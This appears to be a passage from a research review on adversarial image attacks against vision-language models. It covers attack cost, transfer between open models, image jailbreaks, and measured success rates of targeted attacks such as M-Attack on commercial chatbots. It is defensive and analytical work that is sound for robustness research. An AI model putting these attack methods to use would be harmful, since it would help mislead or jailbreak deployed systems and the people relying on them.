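Staging should help with exact-output attacks too, at least on undefended models. Against undefended LLaVA at 2/255, a tester who ran 500 iterations on all 150 combinations of string and photograph, and 10,000 only on the 61 failures, would need 685,000 iterations instead of 1.5 million. At 4/255 the short attack always succeeded, so 75,000 iterations would be enough. Staging would save proportionally less over the whole test of 1,500 attacks, about 13.3 million iterations instead of 15 million, because most of the attacks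 are on defended models, where the short runs almost always fail.

#### Attacking the encoder alone

Attacking the vision encoder without running the language model saves most of the compute. With 576 picture tokens in both cases, an iteration through a 300-million-parameter encoder takes about one twenty-fourth as much compute as one through the whole 7-billion-parameter model. On those figures, 10,000 iterations take about 70 seconds. An encoder attack has a looser goal, though, so its failure to produce an exact string is little evidence that an attack on the whole model would fail.

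#### Training a generator once

In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) removed the search for each new picture by training a network, the generator, to turn a target picture into noise. An unchanged CLIP encoder converts the target into a list of 512 numbers. The generator turns that list into a noise pattern, which the researchers add to an unrelated picture. During training, the generator learns to make the encoder's output for the noisy picture resemble its output for the target. To save compute, they pair each noise pattern with several different pictures at a time.

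The training used LAION-400M, about 400 million pictures from the web, and needed no labels. After training, each new target takes one pass through the encoder and one through the generator, with no gradient computation. If training costs T and each use costs u, the average cost of n attacks is T/n + u. A large T adds little to this average if many people download and use the finished generator.

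Liu and Lao used the public weights without retraining, and report that each new photograph takes essentially no extra computation. The noise depends only on the target, so they could add the same pattern to any number of photographs. But the generator can't be aimed at a chosen phrase, which helps explain why their attack disturbed many answers and planted almost no messages.

### "Too expensive to be a practical threat"

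People sometimes dismiss these attacks because of the compute they need. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A strong targeted attack needs thousands of iterations through a large model.
2. Thousands of iterations cost more than an attacker can afford.
3. The attacker has to pay that cost again for each victim.
4. The attacker has no cheaper way to run the attack.

If all four are true, few attackers will bother. Some exact strings do need thousands of iterations at 1/255 or 2/255. But 500 were enough for all six strings against LLaVA at 4/255, and an attacker whose picture only has to look unsuspicious may well be able to use the larger perturbation.

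The claim that attacks are too expensive is the weakest part of the argument. Almost anyone who can run the software can afford half an hour on a rented GPU, and that would hardly change if the true cost were ten times the estimate. The mistake may come partly from reading research papers, where researchers complain about compute because they attack thousands of pictures.

The cost recurs only in some situations, such as live video. At 30 frames a second, about five frames go by during a single iteration, and a separate 10,000-iteration attack on every frame would keep about 50,000 GPUs busy. The cost also recurs when every input is new, as when a user photographs a menu and immediately asks for a translation. The attacker doesn't have that photograph in advance and can't optimise it in time. In both cases the argument from cost is sound for attacks computed separately for each input.

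An attacker could instead prepare one noise pattern that works on many pictures, or use a trained generator. Either option lowers the cost further, but a pattern that has to work on many pictures may need a larger perturbation budget, as the images that Bailey and colleagues trained for many instructions seemed to.

If a picture stays the same, one attack is enough for any number of viewers. This applies to a product photograph, an advertisement or a picture on a popular web page. If the model's owner updates the model, the attacker may have to run the attack again, which adds half an hour for each update.

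Staged runs, encoder attacks and generators are ways to run the attack with less computation, and they need the least when the attacker's goal is loose. Someone who wants a content filter to mistake one kind of scene for another may never need the more compute-intensive attack.

Even a sound argument from cost wouldn't show that a model is robust, though it may justify spending the security budget on something else.

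### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A better reason for doubt is that attackers have easier options. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They want researchers to describe attackers in terms of costs as well as what they could do in principle.

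*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, written jointly by researchers and practitioners, is based on three case studies. Their material includes 100 phishing pages that evaded detection and the entries to a 2021 contest in fooling phishing detectors. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues make the related criticism that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

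Later work on network intrusion detection relies heavily on this position. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises it as finding no attacker who computes gradients in real attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) goes further, arguing that most defences against such attacks use a lot of resources for little benefit in this field. An intruder can't see the detector's gradients and usually can't query it. Network traffic features also depend on one another, so the intruder can't change them freely. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical.

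An attacker can also try a cheaper method against vision-language models, which is to write an instruction on a sign or a screenshot and hope the model follows it. This doesn't require a GPU. If it works, the attacker has no reason to spend even $4 on invisible noise.

But an attacker's choice of method depends on the defences in place. Invisible changes become more attractive if a service starts ignoring visible instructions or users become suspicious of them. The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence for images than for phishing pages, because victims wouldn't notice a change of one or two levels per colour value and would probably blame the wrong answer on an ordinary mistake by the model. Few such attacks would therefore come to light, though this doesn't show that they are happening.

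An attacker also doesn't need gradients to search systematically. The 2025 study of malware detection considers an attacker who changes a file at random, keeps whichever version works best and repeats. This is the same search as in the gradient attack, except that the changes are random.

Gradients are impractical against intrusion detectors for reasons that don't apply to open vision-language models. Anyone can download these models' weights, and an attacker can change each colour value in a picture independently. Attackers also rarely had a phishing detector's weights when they made the choice that Apruzzese and colleagues observed in 2022.

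## Testing transfer between open models

An attacker who can't see the target's weights may have to rely on transfer, and open models are the best place to measure how often transfer works. The tester has both models' weights, so when an image fails to transfer, a white-box attack on the target can show whether the target is hard to attack or just different from the surrogate. Class-targeted attacks often transfer between image classifiers. Between vision-language models, results range from almost complete transfer to none.

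### Why class-targeted transfer looked so hard

Until about 2020, researchers thought that class-targeted attacks hardly transferred, and the best results came from methods that trained extra networks for every target label. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) found that much of the difficulty arose because most testers stopped the attacks too early. They ran 20 iterations or fewer, which was normal for untargeted attacks because those converge quickly.

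Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, each with a target label fixed in advance, and a budget of 16/255. Their attack takes sign steps like PGD's, but adds momentum, smooths the gradient and randomly resizes the picture at each iteration. The table shows how often pictures computed on the classifier ResNet-50 produced the target label on three classifiers with other designs.

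| Tested on | Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Target logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16 | Target logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception-v3 | Target logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

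The two losses look almost equally good on DenseNet-121 after 20 iterations, but they are 30 percentage points apart after 300. The longer run still takes only about three seconds per picture on a single GPU.

Short runs can rank attacks in the wrong order. In another test, Zhao and colleagues attacked several classifiers at once and tested the resulting images on another that they had held back. After 20 iterations, a more elaborate loss from earlier work had a higher success rate than cross-entropy (56.8% versus 51.6%), but after 100 iterations cross-entropy was ahead, with 87.7% versus 84.4%.

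#### Why the target logit transfers better

With cross-entropy, the gradient on the target's logit z_t has magnitude 1 − p_t, which approaches zero as p_t, the surrogate's probability for the target label, approaches 1. Zhao and colleagues maximise z_t directly, which keeps that gradient constant, and they attribute the better results to this.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a sign step ignores the size of the gradient. With cross-entropy, the attack follows the direction

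(1 − p_t) · (∇z_t − Σ qᵢ ∇zᵢ)

where the sum covers all the other labels and qᵢ is label i's share of the remaining probability. Taking the sign removes the factor 1 − p_t, unless it has rounded to zero. The real difference is the sum, which moves the picture away from the labels that are the target's closest rivals on the surrogate. Another model may have different rivals, so that part of the work may be wasted. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the logit margin, which also subtracts the strongest rival, transferred consistently worse than the target logit alone.

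#### What else changes the success rate

The choice of surrogate affects transfer as much as the choice of loss. Adversarial images computed on VGG-16 transferred to DenseNet-121 only 13.2% of the time, and those computed on Inception-v3 transferred to any other classifier at most 5.3% of the time. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the tester picked a poor surrogate.

The target label also affects the transfer rate. When the target was the label that the classifier ranked second for the clean picture, the logit attack transferred 83.8% of the time and cross-entropy 89.9%. When the target was the label ranked last out of 1,000, the rates fell to 52.8% for the logit attack and 25.1% for cross-entropy, so a tester who tries only easy targets would choose cross-entropy even though it does much worse on hard ones.

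All these rates also depend on a fairly large perturbation budget. In a test with ten target labels, halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 reduced transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 from 75.9% to 44.5%. When the attack used four related surrogates together, the rate fell only from 99.4% to 92.6%. None of these tests used budgets as small as 1/255 or 2/255.

### When more iterations stop helping

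Running a transferred attack for longer can make it worse, because the search improves the picture only for the surrogate, whereas a white-box attack that keeps its best picture can't get worse. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports transfer at five points between 10 and 400 iterations. The table gives the class-targeted success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, at 16/255 and with the target-logit loss.

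| Attack | 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sign steps | 0.9% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| With momentum | 3.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| With random resizing | 8.4% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.2% | 62.6% |
| With momentum, smoothing and resizing | 16.3% | 66.9% | 71.4% | 73.4% | 74.9% |
| The same, plus reverse perturbation | 16.3% | 66.7% | 85.2% | 85.7% | 88.5% |

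The fourth row is the attack Zhao and colleagues used, and its 73.4% after 300 iterations is close to their 72.5%. Their advice to run longer doesn't apply to every attack. Plain sign steps, in the first row, gained nothing after the first 100 iterations, so a tester could have run them for 10,000 and learned little about transfer.

The usual explanation for poor transfer is overfitting. The search finds a picture that exploits details of the surrogate that other models don't share. Random resizing helps because a pattern that works only at one exact size or position stops lowering the loss. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a 2026 review, reports an extreme case in which a targeted attack succeeded on every picture against its surrogate but transferred poorly to other architectures.

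Qin and colleagues treat the loss as a landscape. If the search ends in a narrow pit, the same picture has a high loss on a slightly different model, because that model's pit is in a slightly different place. On a wide, flat valley floor, a small shift raises the loss only a little. At each iteration, their method finds the small extra change that would raise the loss most, then improves the picture as if that change had already been made. The label "400 iterations" in the last row is misleading, because the extra search starts after iteration 100 and adds eight passes per iteration, so the attack uses 2,800 passes instead of 400. The comparison is still informative, because the ordinary attack had almost levelled off by then.

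In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), mean targeted success against six commercial services rose from 69.5% at 100 iterations to 85.5% at 300, but it also stopped improving after that.

A high transfer rate between similar classifiers also does not show that an attack will transfer to a very different one. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are both convolutional networks, which process a picture by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Qin and colleagues tried the attack from the fourth row on a vision transformer, which compares patches from all over the picture, and it produced the target label 0.4% of the time. A separate untargeted version succeeded 27.9% of the time. Their strongest combination of methods raised the targeted rate to 7.4% and the untargeted rate to 60.2%.

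That gap between targeted and untargeted success is a reason to distrust the most common transfer test, which is untargeted and allows noise of up to 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that this test can overestimate transfer, because that much noise may simply spoil the picture and an untargeted attack counts any resulting mistake as a success. The study adds an untargeted test at 4/255 and a targeted one at 16/255, and treats a targeted test at 4/255 as an overly strict stress test. It also uses only pictures that every surrogate and target system gets right before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as transfers.

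### The more exact the target, the worse it transfers

A class-targeted attack on ImageNet aims for one of 1,000 labels, while an attack with a target of five English words aims for one of about 10²⁶ possible sequences, assuming a vocabulary of 170,000 words. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) call this difference target precision in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They hypothesize that attacks with more precise targets transfer less well, even when they succeed equally often on the surrogate model.

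They tested it on CIFAR-10 by making the attack's targets more precise, so that it had to control the classifier's k most likely labels, in order, rather than only the top one. With k = 3, for example, the classifier might have to rank "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third for a picture of an airplane. White-box success stayed above 95% for every k they tried. Transfer to another model was above 30% for k = 1, but fell to nearly 10% as k grew, which is about what guessing would achieve.

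A typical targeted attack on a speech recogniser is meant to replace the whole transcript with another sentence. Olivier and colleagues chose a less precise target, which was to add the word "But" before the correct transcript. They trained five small speech recognisers, computed 100 attacked recordings on each, and tested them on the other four. On average, 18% transferred. In earlier work by Abdullah and colleagues, attacks targeting whole sentences transferred 0% of the time.

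The CIFAR-10 test is the better evidence because only the target changed. The whole-sentence result for speech comes from an older type of recogniser, so the gap between 0% and 18% may be partly due to differences between the models.

Olivier and colleagues explain the effect by the features that two models share, meaning the patterns in the input that both have learned to use. A more precise target relies on more features, and the attack can fail if the second model lacks any one of them. If each token of a target string transferred with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, a string of ten tokens would transfer only 11% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, so this calculation is rough, but it suggests why an exact-output attack could work perfectly on one model and almost never on another.

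#### An exception in speech recognition

If transfer depends on shared features, attacks with precise targets should transfer between models that have learned nearly the same features. Olivier and colleagues found such models among speech recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings. They created 85 adversarial recordings using two of these models together, with 10,000 iterations, and tested them on 12 others.

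Six of the 12 models reproduced between 50% and 81% of the target sentence. Two more, with different pretraining data, reached about 20%. The four models without self-supervised pretraining stayed below 8%. These figures are based on the word error rate, so a half-correct sentence scores about 50%. They don't show how often a model reproduced the whole sentence exactly, the stricter standard used above for vision-language models.

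Pretraining does seem to be the cause. When Olivier and colleagues compared versions of one architecture with and without it, attacks computed on the well-trained pretrained versions partly transferred to other pretrained versions but not to those trained from scratch. In another experiment, success on the surrogate was again a poor predictor of transfer. Without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, the attack converged faster on the surrogate but didn't transfer.

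### Two models with the same vision encoder

Vision-language models can have even more in common than similar pretraining, because developers often build them around the same encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use the original CLIP encoder, but they have different language models and connect them to it in different ways. Schlarmann and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on each model using COCO images, at 4/255, and tested the resulting images on the other model. They then repeated the test after replacing that model's encoder with an adversarially trained one.

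The table gives the average CIDEr scores. The TeCoA and FARE encoders are the versions trained at 4/255. In the two rows with the original CLIP, 1.1 and 3.1 are the white-box results.

| Model and encoder that captioned the pictures | Clean pictures | Attack computed on OpenFlamingo | Attack computed on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, original CLIP | 79.7 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA | 66.9 | 69.9 | 65.0 |
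| OpenFlamingo, FARE | 74.1 | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA, TeCoA | 88.3 | 93.5 | 95.7 |
| LLaVA, FARE | 102.4 | 108.8 | 105.3 |

With the original encoder, the attacks transferred well in both directions. OpenFlamingo's score fell by 90% and LLaVA's by 78%, even though the attacker never used the target's language model. When the target had an adversarially trained encoder, the attacks did no measurable damage. Most scores were slightly higher than on clean pictures, but this is probably a sampling effect, since the clean scores cover all the available pictures and the attacked scores cover only 500.

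Adversarial images computed on LLaVA with the original CLIP failed on LLaVA with FARE, although the two versions have the same language model and connector. The images worked on OpenFlamingo, which shares only the original CLIP encoder with the model they were computed on. For an untargeted attack, the encoder seems to matter far more than the rest of the model, because no language model can recover the right caption from vectors that no longer describe the picture.

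The test doesn't show that FARE protects a model from transfer attacks in general. Schlarmann and colleagues made every adversarial image using an undefended encoder, but an attacker who suspects that the target uses FARE can download FARE and attack it directly. White-box attacks on FARE do make LLaVA's captions much worse, and some of that damage might well carry over to another model with the same encoder. They also didn't test whether an image that makes one model output a chosen sentence transfers between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA. That would probably be much harder, because it requires a specific output rather than just a worse caption.

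### Forty models and almost no transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test between vision-language models. It covered more than 40 open models, 18 of which the team had built. The goal was more demanding because each picture had to work as a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with harmful requests, for many different requests, including ones the attack hadn't used. Another language model scored the answers by how harmful and useful they were.

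The attack had no perturbation budget, so it could set each colour value to any of its 256 levels. It worked on every model whose weights it used, usually within 500 iterations, whether or not the underlying language model had been safety-trained. But images computed on just one of the 30 models had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model.

Attacking several models at once greatly improves transfer between classifiers, but it didn't help here. Schaeffer and colleagues formed three groups of eight models and computed one picture for each group. Each picture worked on all eight members of its group and on no model outside it. Fooling eight models took about as many iterations as fooling one.

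They suggest that a picture gives the attacker too much freedom. There are about 10 to the power 1,900,000 possible pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, compared with roughly 10 to the power 100 possible short text attacks. With so many options, the attacker can find a picture that works on eight particular models without exploiting anything that models have in common. If so, adding more surrogates is an inefficient way to make a picture work on other models.

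#### Transfer between near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which attacks would transfer. They took four models that had started from the same encoder, language model and random connector weights, and had been trained on overlapping data. An image optimized against one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model's score was about 87.5%.

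Next, they attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tried the picture on later versions of the same model. Transfer weakened as training continued. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

A different training procedure was enough to prevent transfer. Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Pictures computed on a model trained jointly from the start didn't work on one whose connector was trained alone first, even when both models started from identical weights.

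When the attack used eight very similar surrogates, it scored almost as high on the held-back model as on the surrogates, unless the held-back model had the two-stage training. An attacker rarely has eight near-copies of a hidden model. But a company that deploys a lightly retrained public model gives attackers one very close surrogate, so it shouldn't be reassured that attacks failed to transfer between unrelated models.

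#### How this fits with the caption test

A difference in goals could explain why a shared encoder was enough for strong transfer in the test on OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, but not in the work by Schaeffer and colleagues. To ruin a caption, an attack only has to make the encoder's vectors misleading. To make a model answer many harmful requests, the vectors also have to push its language model in one particular direction, and their effect will differ with a different connector or language model. This explanation is an inference, because no one has tested both goals on the same pairs of models.

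Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable attacks are impossible, and they say they lacked the compute to try more sophisticated methods. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) have since reported image attacks that do transfer between vision-language models, and they attribute the earlier failures to overfitting to a single surrogate. So although the 2024 result is good evidence about the standard attack of the time, it gives little reason to think a hidden model is safe.

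### Shared inputs and private representations

Adversarial images transfer easily between classifiers but badly between vision-language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that transfer depends on where the attack makes its change. All models receive the same kind of input, so a change to the input has much the same effect on each. But each model has its own representation, the vectors it computes from the input, and a change made there may have no meaningful effect in another model.

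#### The proof

Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as a weighted sum of them, f(x) = w · φ(x). A second network stores these numbers differently, as Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input.

If the attacker changes the input to x + δ, both outputs change by the same amount because the networks are the same function, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. These are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which an arbitrary Q won't satisfy.

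In the simplest case, H is 2 and the second network stores the two numbers in reverse order. Suppose the first network's output is its first number, so the second network's output is its second number. Adding 0.5 to the first number in both networks raises the first network's output by 0.5 and leaves the second network's output unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues also work out what happens if Q is a random rotation or reflection and the attacker has found the best change for the first network. The share of the effect that reaches the second network is then the cosine of a random angle. Its average is zero and its variance is 1/H. Half the time, the change even moves the second output the wrong way. For large H, the typical size of the share is about

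√(2 / (πH))

or 1.2% for a representation of 4,096 numbers. The probability that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

#### The experiments

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on image classifiers. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, and looked for one change that would give 20 pictures of the same class a chosen label. Changes to the pictures worked about as well on the other networks as on the one attacked. Changes to the numbers inside the network worked only on the attacked one, except that changes at the first layer occasionally transferred to some extent, perhaps because the networks hadn't diverged much by that layer.

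The attacks on language models added 80 freely chosen vectors before the user's request, where the vectors of ordinary words would go. These attacks worked on the model they were built on, though their success varied widely from run to run, and they almost never worked on independently developed models. Text attacks, by contrast, often transferred between vision-language models, although the success rate on individual models ranged from 0% to 100%.

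In their last experiments, Gupta and colleagues looked for conditions under which attacks on representations do transfer. They briefly retrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved 13 versions along the way. Attacks with added vectors consistently transferred between these versions. The versions also had very similar representations. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was above 0.9 for every pair, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

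Gupta and colleagues then measured the vectors that vision-language models compute from pictures. Just after the connector, no two models had similar vectors. When they skipped the encoder and connector and attacked the language model directly through those vectors, the attack did transfer. This suggests that image attacks stop transferring at the connector, which agrees with the earlier finding that training the connector differently was enough to prevent transfer. The direct attack is little use to an attacker who can only supply a picture, because another model's encoder and connector will turn that picture into different vectors.

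#### Does the account cover pictures?

By the definition in the proof, changing a picture's pixels is an attack on the shared input, so it should transfer. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real input of a vision-language model, and that a picture acts more like a disturbance of its internal vectors. The proof doesn't establish this analogy. It shows only that attacks on the input transfer between networks that compute the same function. Two vision-language models can agree on ordinary photographs and still react very differently to an attacked one.

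The caption test also limits the analogy, because pixel changes transferred well between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA. All the results fit the idea that a change to a picture transfers as far as the models process it in the same way. A shared encoder is enough to transfer a change that makes the description wrong, but a change that conveys a precise instruction also has to work through the connector and the language model.

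Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that no one has shown their similarity measures predict transfer. A second measure they used also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models, so a high score on it alone doesn't indicate a risk of transfer. They didn't study models that process pictures and text together from the first layer, but they note that Rando and colleagues had earlier tried to transfer image jailbreaks between such models and also failed.

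### What an average leaves out

An attacker who knows that the transfer rate is 70% still can't tell whether a particular image will work. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) argues that this makes transfer much less dangerous in practice. Its example is someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low because failure could mean arrest.

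To see whether an attacker could do better than an average, they gave the attacker almost complete knowledge of the targets. They trained one small network on handwritten digits as the surrogate, then 100 target networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They took 1,000 pictures, made 100 attacked versions of each, and measured what share of the targets each version fooled.

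That share varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over the whole set, but very little between versions of the same picture, where the standard deviation averaged 0.02. The original picture therefore mattered far more than the exact change. Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't predict whether an example will fool a particular hidden model. But their results suggest that an attacker who can train similar networks could improve the odds by testing which pictures tend to transfer and using only those, though no single attempt would be certain to work.

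Uncertainty about transfer matters more to the traveller at the airport, who gets one attempt, than to someone who puts altered pictures on web pages. That person can publish hundreds, and a picture that doesn't transfer just gets an ordinary description that nobody has reason to question.

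## Reading the tests on commercial vision-language services

Outsiders can't run a white-box attack on a commercial service, so they can't tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the surrogate was poor. Successes are easier to interpret, and since 2025 researchers have reported success rates of up to 100% on some services. But these rates depend heavily on what each study counts as a success. Published figures for the same attack on Claude 3.5 range from 3% to 52%.

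### From Bard to GPT-6

In 2023, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested adversarial pictures, computed on open models, on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the method moved a picture's features away from those of the original, so the attack was untargeted. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had a 22% success rate and a 5% rejection rate. When Li and colleagues used the same method to try to make newer services describe a chosen picture instead of the one they were shown, it succeeded only 4% to 9% of the time.

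Their own attack, M-Attack, did far better. In March 2025 they reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. M-Attack is content-targeted and uses only open CLIP encoders. It changes the picture until every encoder maps it to a vector similar to the target photograph's.

Older attacks matched the whole image at once. M-Attack matches a different random portion at each iteration, so a pattern that works only on the whole image no longer helps. Whole-image matching reached the highest similarity on the surrogates but had the lowest success on the services. This resembles the overfitting that limits transfer between classifiers.

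Three later content-targeted or untargeted attacks, and one direct successor, extend this line of work:

- SGHA-Attack, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, aims at several generated pictures of the target and also matches the encoders' intermediate layers.
- PSI, by Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, works the target's features into the picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that refines a picture in many small steps.
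- GDA, by Zhang and colleagues, is untargeted and concentrates its changes on the parts of the picture that matter most for a caption.
- M-Attack-V2, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, averages the gradient over several portions of the picture, because the gradients from two successive portions turned out to be almost unrelated.

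| Attack | Surrogates | Perturbation budget | Iterations | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 CLIP encoders | 16/255 | 300 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, Gemini 2.0 |
| SGHA-Attack | 3 CLIP encoders | 8/255 or 16/255 | 100 or 300 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 |
| PSI | 3 CLIP encoders | No fixed limit per colour value | One diffusion run | GPT-5, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-4 |
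| GDA | 3 CLIP encoders | 8/255 on average | 100 | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 CLIP encoders | 16/255 | 300 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 |

The main results for M-Attack, SGHA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on these services each come from 100 pictures, so a measured rate of 50% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

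GDA's budget of 8/255 is not an ordinary ε. It is an average over the picture, and the attack gives more of it to the regions that matter for the caption. With the published settings, the limit for a pixel is

0.2 × 8/255 + 0.8 × m × 8/255

where m is the pixel's relevance divided by the average relevance. An irrelevant pixel may change by 1.6/255, but one with twice the average relevance may change by 14.4/255. Comparing GDA with an attack that keeps every colour value within 8/255 therefore favours GDA.

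These attacks take little computing. Zhao and colleagues measured 22 seconds per picture for M-Attack on one consumer graphics card, which would cost about a cent at $2 an hour. A light version of M-Attack-V2 took 24 seconds. Neither attack needs thousands of iterations. M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 iterations than M-Attack did after 500 on all six services.

### Which services resisted

The next table gives targeted success rates at 16/255. The M-Attack figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 come from Li and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhao and colleagues. A dash means neither study reports a comparable figure in its main comparisons.

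| Service | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 | 29% | – |
| Claude 3.7, with extended thinking | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |
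| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |

In 2025, Claude looked robust and GPT looked vulnerable, but the order is reversed among the newer models. A buyer who had chosen a vendor based on the 2025 figures would have been misled, because the robustness of particular model versions didn't carry over to their successors.

The rise in attack success on Claude is clearer than the fall on GPT. The newer tests used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge instead of GPT-4o, so some of the change could come from the scoring. A stricter measure counts an attack as a success only if the description contains every keyword that people assigned to the target picture. On that measure, M-Attack's success rate rose from 3% on Claude 3.5 to 30% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, but fell only from 13% on GPT-4o to 10% on GPT-6 Astra and 6% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

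Some of Claude's earlier resistance probably came from a poor match with the surrogates. Zhao and colleagues ran their attack with four pairs of open encoders. The attack succeeded on GPT-4o 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair. On Claude 3.7, the success rate was 5%, 6% and 16% for three of the pairs and 70% for the other. Testing only the first three would have made Claude 3.7 look robust. A poor match may also explain some of GPT-6's resistance. Adding two surrogates that aren't CLIP encoders raised success from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

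#### More reasoning made little difference

In the 2025 tests, models that reason before they answer were about as easy to fool as the ordinary versions. M-Attack succeeded on 94% of pictures with o1 and 95% with GPT-4o. Its success rates with and without thinking were 35% and 37% for Claude 3.7, and 81% and 78% for Gemini 2.0. M-Attack-V2 reached 100%, 96% and 99% on GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

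Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasoning takes place in text, after a vision component that both versions probably share. That explanation fits o3 less well, because o3 can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. M-Attack-V2 still succeeded against o3 on 98% of pictures. In one example, o3 marked the central area as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but its final answer still resembled the target.

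#### How repeatable the rates are

Zhao and colleagues report success rates that differ by up to 18 percentage points for what appear to be the same settings. M-Attack-V2 succeeds against GPT-6 Luna 76% of the time in the main comparison, 58% in the test of perturbation budgets and 72% in the test of step sizes. Against GPT-6 Astra, the rates are 60%, 68% and 69%, respectively. The services used their default sampling, so their answers can vary each time, and 100 pictures are too few to average out this variation.

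The larger test, on 1,000 pairs of pictures, is therefore the better guide. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 53% of pairs with GPT-6 Astra, 52% with GPT-6.1 Sol, 61% with GPT-6 Luna, 88% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% with Grok 4.7. Most of these are lower than the headline figures, but M-Attack-V2 still did much better on the three GPT-6 models than earlier attacks, none of which exceeded 36% on any of them. This test didn't include Claude.

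### One attack on Claude 3.5, measured several ways

Wang and colleagues give two success rates for each attack. One counts every picture that misled the service, and the other counts only those that produced the attacker's target. They used GPT-4 to judge both. Their results for Claude 3.5 at 16/255, with 300 iterations and 100 pictures, show how much the choice of rate matters. The table includes MF-ii, an older attack that matches whole pictures.

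| Attack | Misled Claude 3.5 | Produced the target |
|---|---|---|
| MF-ii | 19% | 0% |
| M-Attack | 52% | 7% |
| SGHA-Attack | 67% | 26% |

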